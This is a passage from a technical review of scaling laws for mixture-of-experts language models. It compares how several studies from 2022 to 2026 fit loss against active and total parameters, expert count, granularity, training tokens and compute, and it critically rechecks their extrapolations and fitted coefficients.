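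Later papers tend to cite the limit and leave out the recommendation. Tian and colleagues say the study found an efficiency advantage "only up to a certain scale", and Krajewski and colleagues say it predicts that sparse models underperform above 1 trillion parameters. Both are fair descriptions of the S-BASE formula, but they make an uncertain extrapolation sound like a finding.

The team advised researchers to look for a router with c close to zero. The expert slope would then be the same at every size, and there would be no cutoff. If the S-BASE slope stayed at 0.019, its measured value at 1.3 billion active parameters, 64 experts would multiply effective size by about 2.7 at any larger scale, whereas the fitted law gives a factor of 1.2 at 100 billion.

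The routers RL-R and HASH keep improving up to higher expert counts than S-BASE, but in large models their larger c outweighs this advantage. With S-BASE and unlimited experts, a model with 10 billion active parameters would match a dense model about 3.1 times its size, compared with 2.2 times for RL-R and 1.9 times for HASH. The team also warned that anyone proposing a new router should test it at several model sizes and expert counts, because a result at one size can't be extrapolated.

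### Tokens at the cutoff

The cutoff also applies to models with hundreds of billions of active parameters trained on only 130 billion tokens. At the S-BASE cutoff of 937 billion parameters, that is 0.14 tokens per parameter. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need about 19 trillion tokens, 144 times as many. Even at the HASH cutoff, the model would see only 1.6 tokens per parameter. The prediction is therefore about how two badly undertrained models compare, and developers would be unlikely to train a model this way.

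Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more training tokens, though they couldn't tell by how much from their small test of longer training. In their talk, they said the limit "isn't some fundamental limitation of routing" and tied it to the details of the training setup. Krajewski and colleagues go further and attribute the cutoff to the fixed token count.

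## Experiments that vary training data and expert size

The 2022 study trained every model on 130 billion tokens and made every expert as wide as the feed-forward layer it replaced, although developers normally vary both. Krajewski and colleagues argued in 2024 that these two choices put large sparse models at a disadvantage. They concluded that a sparse model beats a dense one at any training budget if its token count and expert size are suitable.

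Hoffmann and colleagues had already made the argument about tokens. At a fixed token count, limited training holds larger models back more, so reducing the size penalty matters less as models grow.

This objection is strong against the cutoff, which describes models trained on 0.14 to 1.6 tokens per active parameter, but weaker against the decline that Clark and colleagues measured. Their largest models were trained on about 100 tokens per active parameter, five times the usual rule of thumb, and the benefit of doubling the number of experts had already fallen by nearly half. Those models look less well trained if idle parameters are counted, because the largest had only 0.6 tokens per stored parameter.

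The argument about expert size is simpler: higher granularity gives the router finer choices at the cost of a little extra routing.

### A law that includes tokens and granularity

Krajewski and colleagues ran over 100 experiments on C4 web text. Their sparse models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, of which only 3 to 85 million were active, and trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Expert layers replaced every feed-forward layer and had 64 times the parameters of an ordinary one (an expansion rate of 64). Granularity ranged from 1 to 16. For comparison, the team trained dense models of 3 to 85 million parameters.

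They fitted the formula

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is total parameters, D is training tokens, G is granularity and c is the floor, 0.47 in this fit. Granularity appears only in the size term because longer training helped models of every granularity by about the same amount. The constant a limits what narrow experts can achieve. Without it, a tiny model with infinitely fine experts would have no size penalty. The team reasoned that a sparse model should not beat a dense model with the same total parameters, all of them active.

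| Model | a | α (size) | b | β (data) | g | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, expansion 64 | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| Sparse, expansion 16 | 19.64 | 0.124 | 57.07 | 0.169 | 1.18 | 0.986 |
| Dense | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | – | – |

Sparse models gain less than dense models from added size and more from added data. Doubling the size of a sparse model with expansion 64 cuts its size term by 7.7%, against 8.4% for a dense model. Doubling the tokens cuts its data term by 9.7%, against 8.4% for a dense model. The size exponent also falls as the expansion rate rises, from 0.126 for dense models to 0.124 and then 0.115, which is a mild version of the interaction found in 2022.

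Raising granularity from 1 to 16 lowers the size term by about 8%, as much as doubling the total parameters would. The best granularity rises with the budget, from 8 for a model with 100 million active parameters to 64 for one with 300 billion, because large models can handle the routing overhead more easily. The ordinary expert width was almost never the best choice.

### The claimed 20-fold saving

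Using this law, the team found the best model size, token count and granularity for each training budget. They calculated how much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of dense to sparse compute, called the efficiency leverage, was about 20 at a sparse budget of 10^20 FLOPs and over 40 beyond 10^25.

The printed coefficients roughly reproduce the first figure. They predict a loss of 2.49 for a sparse model with a billion active parameters trained with 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, and a dense model needs about 19 times as much compute to match it. This ratio would be about 11 with experts of ordinary width, so narrower experts contribute roughly a factor of two. At 5 × 10^25 FLOPs the printed coefficients give a ratio of about 28 rather than 40, though rounding could explain most of the difference.

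These budgets are far larger than any in the study. The largest runs, both dense and sparse, used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. A sparse model with a budget of 10^20 FLOPs would use five times as much compute as those runs, and the dense model it is compared with would use 100 times as much. At 10^25 FLOPs, the sparse model would use 500,000 times as much.

The optimal balance between model size and training tokens is also an extrapolation. Every model in the study was trained on at least 160 tokens per active parameter, but the optimum under the scaling law is about 29 for a model with a billion active parameters and 8 for one with a trillion.

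The evidence that the saving grows with scale is weaker still. When compute is split optimally between size and tokens, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). With the exponents in the table, this power is 0.0645 for sparse models with expansion 64 and 0.0632 for dense ones, a difference of 2%. To check stability, the team refitted the sparse law without the 20% of models with the lowest loss. They described the result as almost unchanged, but its exponents of 0.114 and 0.140 give a power of 0.0628. This is below the value from the original dense fit, so the saving would shrink slowly with scale. The fit for expansion 16 gives 0.0715, which supports a growing saving.

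### Re-examining the cutoff

In a section titled "MoE is Always More Efficient", Krajewski and colleagues attribute the 2022 cutoff to short training, arguing that sparse models need more training to become competitive. If the token count stays fixed as models grow, both kinds eventually become badly undertrained and the dense model performs better. They write that sparse models' advantage only increases when every model is trained on its best token count.

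In their appendix, they accept the 2022 experiments and extrapolations as valid for a fixed number of tokens. They also calculate that their own laws for sparse and dense models cross at 251 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens, 1.9 trillion for 130 billion tokens and 10 trillion for a trillion tokens. The 1.9 trillion figure is about twice the published S-BASE cutoff, so it seems to independently support a cutoff that rises with more training.

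The calculation doesn't show that. The printed equation gives those three figures when G is 1 and N is the same in both laws. But N counts total parameters, and at expansion 64 a sparse model has 43 times as many total parameters as active ones, so the equation compares it with a dense model that does 43 times as much computation per token. The dense model has the lower loss below the crossing and the sparse model has the lower loss above it, the reverse of the 2022 pattern.

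The 2022 cutoff applies to sparse and dense models with equal active parameters. For that comparison, the 2024 coefficients give no cutoff at 130 billion training tokens. With experts of ordinary width, a sparse model with 10 million active parameters matches a dense model about 5 times that size. The ratio rises to about 10 at 1 billion active parameters and about 70 at 100 billion. The last figure is implausible by the team's own reasoning, because it would mean that the sparse model beats a dense model with the same total parameters.

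For 64 experts, the 2022 law gives multipliers of 6.3 at 10 million parameters and 2.8 at a billion. The two laws roughly agree at 10 million, where both teams trained models, but differ widely at a billion. Only Clark and colleagues trained models that large, so the 2022 figure is the better guide there, although their models had experts in only half of the feed-forward layers.

The 2024 law's large multipliers come mostly from its data terms. At 130 billion tokens, the data penalty is 0.72 for sparse models and 1.04 for dense ones, and this difference does not change with model size. The dense figures are based on 22 runs of small models. The appendix therefore neither confirms the cutoff nor gives reliable evidence against it.

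### A joint law for tokens and the number of experts

In 2025, Ludziejewski and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested the effect of training data more thoroughly. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, using 1 to 32 experts and 0.5 to 80 billion tokens of filtered educational web text. Each token went to one expert of ordinary width, so the study varied the amount of data but not the granularity.

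They also tuned the learning rate more carefully than the 2024 study, which used the same peak rate for every model. Using a single rate can favour one architecture over the other. The best rate fell as models grew, and it also fell roughly in proportion to E^−0.25 as the number of experts, E, increased. A model with 32 experts therefore needs about 42% of the rate of a dense model with the same active size.

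The formula lets the number of experts change both terms of the Hoffmann law:

L = a·Ê^δ·N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

Here N counts active parameters and Ê is the saturating expert count from the 2022 law. The exponents carry their own minus signs. The fitted values are:

| Term | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Size | a = 35.91, δ = −0.2285, α = −0.1889, γ = 0.0098 |
| Data | b = 35.98, ω = 0.5529, β = −0.1775, ζ = −0.0259 |
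| Floor and saturation | c = 1.3637, E_start = 2.07, E_max = 290 |

For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to an ordinary Hoffmann law.

| Experts | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4/N^0.182 | 54.0/D^0.197 |
| 8 | 21.8/N^0.168 | 119.9/D^0.234 |
| 32 | 16.5/N^0.156 | 234.7/D^0.265 |

As experts are added, the loss depends less on the number of active parameters and more on the number of training tokens. The team designed the formula to allow both effects, citing the 2022 and 2024 papers, but fitting it to the data could have set either coefficient to zero or reversed its sign.

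The law's typical error was 0.0039 on 30 held-out runs with the lowest losses. Fitting a separate law for each number of experts did no better on those runs, with an error of 0.0041, which is good evidence that the joint formula captures how experts change the loss. The fit was worse for models trained on fewer tokens than they have parameters. The team considers such models impractical, but the S-BASE cutoff falls in that range.

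### The size penalty at a fixed token count

In the joint law, experts multiply the size term by Ê raised to the power δ + γ ln N. This exponent is negative for small models, so experts reduce the size term. It reaches zero when ln N = 0.2285/0.0098, or at about 13 billion active parameters, and beyond that size experts increase the term. The exponent for the data term is ω + ζ ln D, which becomes negative at about 1.9 billion tokens. With more tokens, experts reduce the data term, and the reduction grows with further training.

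At a fixed token count, the first effect shrinks as models grow while the second stays constant, so the benefit of experts declines. The next table compares the predicted cut in loss from 32 experts at 130 billion tokens with the 2022 prediction, using the simplified S-BASE coefficients.

| Active parameters | 2022 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| 100M | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 1B | 6.7% | 5.6% |
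| 10B | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 100B | 1.4% | 3.6% |

The two laws come from experiments with different text, routers and expert placement, yet they predict nearly the same decline up to 10 billion. The size penalty therefore still appears in a study that varied the token count and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

Under the 2025 law, there is no cutoff at 130 billion training tokens, because the penalty in the size term never becomes large enough to cancel the gain in the data term. The benefit instead levels off at around 3% to 4% of the loss. A cutoff appears only below about 3 billion training tokens.

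The decline also depends on the measure. Under the 2025 law, a model with 32 experts and 10 million active parameters has 4.1 times as many effective parameters as active ones. The ratio is 3.2 at a billion active parameters and 4.5 at 100 billion. A large dense model trained on too few tokens gains little from extra parameters, so even a small difference in loss corresponds to many extra parameters.

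Most of these comparisons are extrapolations. The largest model with 32 experts had 321 million active parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens.

### More experts call for more tokens

If compute is fixed, a developer who adds experts should also shrink the active part of the model and train it on more tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best split between active size and training tokens for several compute budgets.

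| Training compute (FLOPs) | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 | 1.7B | 9.7B | 5.7 |
| 10^20 | 32 | 669M | 24.9B | 37 |
| 10^21 | 1 | 5.7B | 29.3B | 5.1 |
| 10^21 | 32 | 2.85B | 58.4B | 20 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 18.8B | 88.6B | 4.7 |
| 10^22 | 8 | 14.4B | 115.8B | 8.0 |
| 10^22 | 32 | 12.2B | 136.9B | 11 |

With a training budget of 10^22 FLOPs, a model with 32 experts should have about a third fewer active parameters than a dense model and train on about 55% more tokens. Training both on the same number of tokens, as in the 2022 experiments, gives at least one of them a poor balance between active parameters and training data.

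The size of this adjustment is uncertain at large budgets. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Performance of Mixture of Experts Large Language Models*, Ludziejewski (2025) refitted the scaling law to random subsets containing 80% of the runs. At 10^20 FLOPs, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the recommended size was 1.5 to 2.1 billion active parameters for dense models and 0.56 to 1.2 billion for models with 32 experts, so the ranges didn't overlap. At 10^22 FLOPs, the ranges were 13.3 to 30 billion and 4.4 to 34.5 billion. The second range contains the first, so the data don't establish a difference between dense and 32-expert models at that budget.

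With the best split for each architecture, the fitted coefficients imply that a model with 32 experts needs about 36% of the compute to match a dense model trained with 10^20 FLOPs, and about 30% to match one trained with 10^22 FLOPs. The efficiency leverage therefore rises from about 2.8 to 3.3, or 9% for each tenfold increase in dense compute.

This supports the 2024 finding that the saving grows with scale, but the saving is much smaller. Narrower experts and a higher expansion rate probably explain some of the gap between 3 and 20, but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the 2024 law gives a leverage of about 11 even for experts of ordinary width. The 2025 estimate deserves more weight because it used larger models and a better-tuned dense baseline.

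The saving in compute applies to pretraining loss and may not carry over fully to tasks. In the thesis, Ludziejewski found that, at the same loss, dense models appeared to do better than sparse models on some benchmarks, including the commonsense test HellaSwag. Results on other benchmarks were similar or slightly favoured sparse models.

### When memory is the limit

Idle experts take up memory, so Ludziejewski and colleagues also looked for the best number of experts when the whole model and the stored data for 16,000 tokens of context must fit on particular hardware.

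| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB (one consumer GPU) | 80 GB (one data-centre GPU) | 640 GB (eight data-centre GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

For a fixed amount of memory, the best number of experts falls as the compute budget grows. With a small budget, the best dense model leaves much of the memory empty, and adding experts fills it with little extra compute. With a large budget, a dense model that fills the memory can be trained on many tokens. Model size then limits performance, and a parameter used for only some tokens lowers the loss less than one used for every token. With 10^24 FLOPs and 80 GB of memory, a dense model is the best choice.

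This decline resembles the 2022 penalty but has a different cause. Here the memory limit means that adding idle parameters reduces the number of active ones, whereas in 2022 the active size stayed fixed as experts were added. Abnar and colleagues, who also varied training compute at a fixed total parameter count, saw the same pattern.

The team tested the prediction that sparse models can outperform dense models even at equal memory. They compared a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters with two sparse models of the same total size, one with two experts and 709 million active parameters and one with four experts and 426 million. Training the dense model on 12 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the sparse models on about 19 and 31 billion tokens, respectively. Both sparse models reached a lower loss than the dense one over a range of amounts of training compute around this point.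 The advantage was probably small, since the fitted law predicts a difference of only about 0.01 to 0.02. The sparse models also need 36% and 61% less compute per token when they run.

The team offered practitioners a rule of thumb that, at a fixed total size, a model with E experts, where E is at most eight, outperforms a compute-optimal dense model if it trains on E times as many tokens. They limited the rule to eight experts because the scaling law becomes unreliable when the token count is very high relative to model size.

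### A penalty restricted to fixed tokens

The 2025 law can separate the effect of size from the effect of tokens. The next table compares sparse models that have 32 experts with dense models of the same active size, trained on the same number of tokens, and shows how much of the loss above the floor the experts remove. In one column every model trains on 130 billion tokens, and in the other each trains on 20 tokens per active parameter.

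| Active parameters | 130 billion tokens | 20 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 19% | 2% |
| 100M | 15% | 7% |
| 1B | 13% | 10% |
| 10B | 11% | 12% |
| 100B | 11% | 12% |

With the same coefficients, the benefit shrinks in the first column and grows in the second. Larger models in the second column also get more tokens, so the reduction in the data term grows by more than the reduction in the size term shrinks.

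These papers limit the 2022 penalty to comparisons with a fixed token count. The interaction between active size and experts has the same sign in the 2025 fit, so they don't refute the penalty. But they weaken its main prediction, that experts stop helping above some size, which now seems to come from extrapolating a fixed-token law to models that nobody would train that way.

The restriction matters only if developers can keep increasing the number of tokens. In the last row of the table, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 trillion tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues note that their recommendations depend on access to large datasets, and they leave open whether the supply of text is effectively unlimited. If developers run out of new text and have to repeat data, the fixed-token column may again be more relevant.

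## Experiments at fixed compute and rival formulas

Developers usually start from a compute budget, so several teams fixed the training compute and asked how sparse a model should be. Abnar and colleagues at Apple did this directly in 2025. The same year, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, fitted a formula for the compute a sparse model saves. Both teams concluded that the benefit of experts does not shrink as budgets rise. Other formulas from the period seem to disagree, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team held fixed and how it measured the benefit.

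### Loss surfaces at equal compute

Under a fixed compute budget, the number of active parameters determines how many tokens a model can train on. With 10^20 FLOPs, a dense model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens. A sparse model with the same total number of parameters, but only a quarter of them active, can train on about 67 billion.

Abnar and colleagues trained models at seven sparsity levels from 0 to 98%, counted as the share of inactive experts, with five budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs. For each budget they fitted a smooth surface that gives the loss for any combination of size and sparsity:

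L = a₁n + a₂n² + b₁s + b₂s² + c₁ns + c₂(ns)² + d

Here n is the logarithm of the total parameter count and s is −log(1 − S), where S is the sparsity. Each halving of the share of active parameters increases s by the same amount, so going from 50% to 75% sparsity is the same step as going from 75% to 87.5%. The team tried polynomials up to the fourth degree and kept the quadratic because it had the lowest cross-validation error. Its typical error on held-out runs was about 0.01.

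With no limit on total parameters, the loss fell steadily with sparsity at every compute budget. As sparsity rose, the best model stored more parameters, activated fewer and trained on more tokens. Fitting a separate curve for each sparsity level and budget, instead of one shared surface, gave the same trends.

When total size was fixed, loss followed a U shape as sparsity increased. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, dense was best at most budgets. For larger models, the best sparsity rose with size, approaching 100% above a threshold size that depends on the budget. A large model with a small budget is undertrained, and using fewer of its parameters per token lets it train on more tokens within that budget.

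The paper is inconsistent about how the best sparsity at a fixed total size changes with the budget. The best sparsity rises with the budget according to the discussion section, but falls according to the results section and an appendix. A fall is more plausible, because it matches what Ludziejewski and colleagues found under memory limits.

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) later mapped the loss over active and total size at 10^20 FLOPs. The loss was lowest in the middle of the map and rose sharply as the total-to-active ratio approached 1. Small errors in choosing the ratio barely raised the loss near the optimum.

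### Whether the gap in loss really holds

Abnar and colleagues saw no significant difference between budgets in how steeply the loss falls with sparsity. They concluded that sparsity has no diminishing effect as compute grows, at least over budgets that differ by a factor of 33. They also fitted a single law to all the budgets:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ·N^γ) + e

N is total parameters and D is training tokens. The first two terms and the floor e come from the Hoffmann law. The fitted λ is −0.167, so the third term shrinks as sparsity rises. The fourth term combines size and sparsity. Its two exponents are almost identical (0.1603 and 0.1595), so it is approximately 17.26 / ((1 − S)·N)^0.16, where (1 − S)·N is roughly the active size. The law therefore has separate terms that raise the predicted loss when a model has few stored parameters and when it has few active ones.

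The printed coefficients allow a test of the claim that the benefit holds. The next table gives the best model size at each budget for a dense model and a 90% sparse model, treating (1 − S)·N as the active size.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Dense loss | Loss at 90% sparsity | Gap | Compute a dense model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^19 | 2.81 | 2.54 | 0.27 | 4.4 times as much |
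| 10^20 | 2.59 | 2.36 | 0.23 | 4.8 times as much |
| 10^21 | 2.27 | 2.09 | 0.18 | 6.2 times as much |

Under this law, the gap in loss shrinks by a third while the efficiency leverage grows by about 40%. Both can happen because the dense curve flattens at large budgets, so closing even a small gap there takes a lot of compute. The benefit of the same models could therefore appear to shrink when measured in loss and grow when measured in compute.

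The law is less reliable than the surfaces. It explained 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in the held-out runs at 98% sparsity, so its predictions for very sparse models deserve little weight.

Sarkar and colleagues got a much better result with nearly the same formula in 2026. They measured sparsity by inactive parameters instead of inactive experts, fitted each expert size separately and held out the models with the most active parameters. Errors on those models were between 0.0002 and 0.0037. Higher sparsity again gave lower loss at every budget. They tested extrapolation to larger models, whereas Abnar and colleagues had tested extrapolation to sparser ones, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable.

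### A formula for the compute saved

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and modelled efficiency leverage directly. They argue that the training text affects leverage less than it affects loss, because leverage compares two models trained on the same data.

They first tuned the learning rate, batch size and split between model size and tokens, separately for dense and sparse models. They then changed one design choice at a time, holding compute per token constant. To vary sparsity, for instance, they kept the number of active experts fixed and enlarged the pool from 2 to 256. They trained each model on more than three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, to imitate the long training runs that developers favour.

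The loss fell with every reduction in the activation ratio A, the share of experts in use, down to the lowest value tested, 0.8%. Leverage also rose with compute for every architecture. At a fixed budget, the loss first fell and then rose as experts became narrower. The team puts the best granularity between 8 and 12, or 16 to 24 by the definition Krajewski and colleagues used. Uneven routing moved the optimum towards wider experts.

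The law combines the three factors:

leverage = Â^(α + γ·(log G)² + β·log G), with α = a + d·log C

C is training compute and G is granularity. Â is the saturating form of the activation ratio, taken from the 2022 law. The fitted upper limit is so large that Â reduces to A + 0.0163. The other coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. The logarithm of compute appears to be base 10 and that of granularity base 2, since those choices reproduce the team's published prediction.

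That prediction is for a model with 3.1% of its experts active, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOPs:

1. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.585, so the granularity part is 0.0167 × 12.85 − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205.
3. The whole exponent is −0.649.
4. Â is 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
5. The leverage is 0.0473^(−0.649), or about 7.2.

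The team later trained Ling-mini-beta and a matched dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their nearly equal losses supported the prediction.

The same steps give the leverage for other designs with a granularity of 12.

| Share of experts active | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 32 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 128 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 19.8 |

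Returns to sparsity diminish in each column. At 10^22 FLOPs, going from 1 in 8 experts active to 1 in 32 doubles the leverage, but going from 1 in 32 to 1 in 128 raises it by only 55%. Because of the constant 0.0163, leverage at that budget could not exceed about 14.5 even with an infinite pool of experts.

In these rows, the benefit grows with compute. With 1 in 32 experts active, each tenfold increase in compute raises the leverage by 26%, compared with 9% under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues for 32 experts of ordinary width. The two laws nearly agree at 10^20 FLOPs, where Tian and colleagues' formula gives 3.3 for wider experts (G = 2) and the joint law gives 2.8. At 10^22 the leverages are 5.3 and 3.3.

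The last column is also a long extrapolation. The architecture experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and a budget of 10^24 is more than 3,000 times larger. The growth in leverage also depends on the team's choice to model loss as a pure power of compute with no floor. Under that assumption, leverage is a power of compute too, and it grows without limit if the sparse curve is even slightly steeper than the dense one. A growth rate of 26% requires a sparse exponent only 10% larger than the dense one. Adding a floor to both curves could change that difference considerably.

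### Tuning and model shape

Tian and colleagues chose their learning rate and batch size using models with 7.8% of experts active. Checks showed that these settings still worked between 4.7% and 10.9%, but the main experiments ranged from 0.8% to 100%. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size shift steadily with the activation ratio. That study used about 20 trillion training tokens on models with 10 to 324 million active parameters, and its rule predicted the best settings for a held-out model with 12 billion total parameters more closely than earlier rules did. Poor settings raise the loss, so Tian and colleagues may have somewhat underestimated the performance of their sparsest models, and therefore the benefit of sparsity.

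Model designers also choose how to split compute between expert layers and attention. Tian and colleagues found that the attention share could range from 20% to 50% with little effect, but *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found a clear best ratio at each compute budget. That ratio shifted towards expert layers as compute grew, and it shifted faster in less sparse models. If this is right, a study that scales up a model with fixed proportions will give large sparse models a slightly worse design than small ones, and some of the benefit of sparsity will appear to fade with size.

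Tian and colleagues, like Krajewski and colleagues, attribute the 2022 result mainly to its fixed number of tokens. Tian's team changed the token count along with the budget and never tried to reproduce the 2022 setting, so their experiments don't contradict the measured decline.

### An optimum at seven active experts

Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, reported optima where the other teams saw steady gains. They ran 446 experiments on models with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and 50 billion tokens, and then tested the result on models of up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The law is

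L = (eG + f/G + mS² + nS)·(1/N^α + k/N_a^α + h·N_a/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_a^α + ε

In the new law, N is total parameters, N_a active parameters, D tokens, G the number of active experts and S the share of those that are shared. The law's average error on the validation runs was 0.0059, compared with 0.015 to 0.018 for the formulas of Krajewski and colleagues and of Abnar and colleagues, refitted to the same runs. The comparison favours the new law partly because it has twelve constants and its authors designed it around these experiments.

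As the number of active experts G increases, eG rises and f/G falls, so the best G is √(f/e) = √(7.2446/0.1577), or about 6.8. For models of typical size, any G from about 4 to 11 raises the loss by less than 0.001 above the minimum, so the exact choice matters little.

The optimum also reflects expert width more than sparsity. Zhao and colleagues held the active size constant while changing G, the number of active experts, so more active experts meant narrower ones. With seven, each expert in their models would be about half as wide as the token's vector, a granularity of roughly 4 as Tian and colleagues define it. Tian and colleagues preferred experts two to three times narrower. The difference may come partly from tuning, because Zhao and colleagues used one peak learning rate for models of every size.

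Their second optimum looks like a stronger objection to sparse designs. The law gives the lowest loss when 43% of all parameters are active in a model of 20 billion parameters, falling to 20% in a model of a trillion. Many recent models activate less than 10%.

But these comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, so they don't account for the extra compute used by a model that does five times as much work per token. For a trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active parameters, the proportions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, moving to the supposed optimum of 204 billion would multiply the compute per token by more than six. According to the law, it would lower the loss by only about 0.02, or roughly 1%. When Zhao and colleagues roughly accounted for compute by stopping once an extra 1% of active parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.005, the recommended share fell to between 5% and 9%.

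The team raised the active share by widening the experts and reducing their number so that the total stayed constant. In one series of models with 2.4 billion parameters and 20 active experts, the pool shrank from 260 routed experts to 18, of which 16 ran for every token. This left the router almost no choice, which probably contributed to the rise in loss at high active shares. The team itself attributes the rise to the distorted structure.

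The laws from Zhao and colleagues and from Abnar and colleagues can be used to check the 2022 decline, though neither group set out to test it. The next table shows how much an eightfold increase in total parameters lowers the loss under each law, with the number of tokens and the active size fixed. The increase starts from a dense model for the law from Abnar and colleagues. The law from Zhao and colleagues doesn't cover dense models, so its increase starts from a total-to-active ratio of 2, with G = 7 and S = 0.31.

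| Active parameters | Abnar and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1B | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10B | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The benefit shrinks with active size in both laws. The last row is beyond both teams' data, but the drop between 100 million and 1 billion parameters is within it. Neither law has a cutoff where more experts start to hurt. As models grow, the gain levels off at about 0.13 in the first law and about 0.03 in the second. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues also has the benefit declining at a fixed token count, with no cutoff.

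### A comparison with a constant number of experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, compared dense models of 48 million to 7 billion parameters with sparse models of 183 million to 3 billion active parameters. They found lower test loss for the sparse models at equal training compute, so the study reports an advantage, with no penalty for sparsity. Their law is

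L = A/(N^α·E^γ) + B/D^β + σ

where N is the compute per token, E the number of experts and σ the floor. It omits the interaction term from 2022. The team justifies this by saying that the fall in benefit is minimal for fewer than 100 experts.

The experiments can't support that statement, because every sparse model had eight experts and used three per token. With E constant, E^γ is a constant that merges with A, so data of this kind can't determine γ or show whether it changes with size. The team fitted the law to models with 200 and 700 million active parameters and correctly predicted the loss curve of one with 1.5 billion. This shows that a Hoffmann-style law works for sparse models with a fixed number of experts, which Ludziejewski and colleagues also found.

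The paper's headline figure, a 16.37% improvement in data utilisation, appears to be a ratio of fitted exponents rather than a measured saving in tokens. In the fits, the best compute per token grows with the training budget to the power of 0.590 for sparse models and 0.507 for dense ones, and the ratio of these exponents is 1.1637.

According to Wang and colleagues, a sparse model should put more of any extra compute into size, and less into tokens, than a dense model should. Tian and colleagues found the reverse, with optimal size growing as compute to the power 0.510 for sparse models and 0.542 for dense ones. The joint law from Ludziejewski and colleagues is closer to Wang and colleagues' result, with implied exponents of 0.63 for models with 32 experts and 0.52 for dense models. All three teams could still be right that sparse models have the advantage at a given budget, but they disagree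 about whether the best sparse model gets closer in active size to the best dense one as budgets rise. In Tian and colleagues' fit, the best sparse model's compute per token falls from 65% of the dense optimum at 10^20 FLOPs to 56% at 10^22. In the joint law, its active size rises from 39% of the dense optimum to 65% over the same range.

### Total and active size in one regression

In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) tested several formulas on one set of runs, which combined seven model sizes with nine expert settings. The models had up to about 3 billion total parameters, and every model in the main regressions trained on 9 billion tokens. They regressed the logarithm of the loss on the logarithms of different variables and compared R², the share of the variation that each formula explains.

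| Variables | R² |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.641 |
| Total parameters | 0.926 |
| Total and active parameters | 0.979 |
| Total parameters and expert ratio | 0.983 |
| Total parameters, expert ratio and their interaction | 0.983 |
| Total parameters, number of experts and number of active experts | 0.985 |
| Total parameters, active parameters and their interaction | 0.988 |

Total size explains far more of the variance than active size does, but this is partly because of which models were chosen. Across the nine expert settings, total size varies by a factor of up to 7 and active size by a factor of only about 3, so total size had more opportunity to show an effect. R² depends on which runs are included, so a set with a wider range of active sizes could rank the two differently.

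The formula with the highest R² contains an interaction, as the 2022 law does, but the team rejected it because of multicollinearity: its variables are so closely correlated that the regression can't separate their effects. Errors in one coefficient can offset errors in another, so the formula can still predict losses well although individual coefficients may be far off or even have the wrong sign.

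Products of logarithms are especially prone to this. Suppose the logarithms of total and active size, x and y, both lie between 7 and 9. Their product equals 8x + 8y − 64 + (x − 8)(y − 8). The first three terms add no information beyond x and y, so the regression has to estimate the interaction from the last term, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The problem is worse in these runs because both total and active size grow with the model's width and depth.

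The team chose the formula with three separate variables:

L ∝ N_total^(−0.052) · n_exp^(0.023) · n_topk^(−0.018)

Here n_exp is the number of experts and n_topk is the number in use. Doubling the experts in a model of fixed width and depth nearly doubles its total size, so the loss changes by a factor of about 2^(−0.052 + 0.023), a fall of 2.0%. Clark and colleagues measured a fall of 1.3% to 2.4% per doubling with S-BASE, so two quite different experiments found effects of similar size. But the 2026 formula has no interaction term, so it gives the same 2.0% at every scale.

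### Is the 2022 coefficient real?

The 2026 regression casts doubt on interaction terms in general, but it is weaker evidence against the 2022 interaction coefficient, c, than the R² table suggests.

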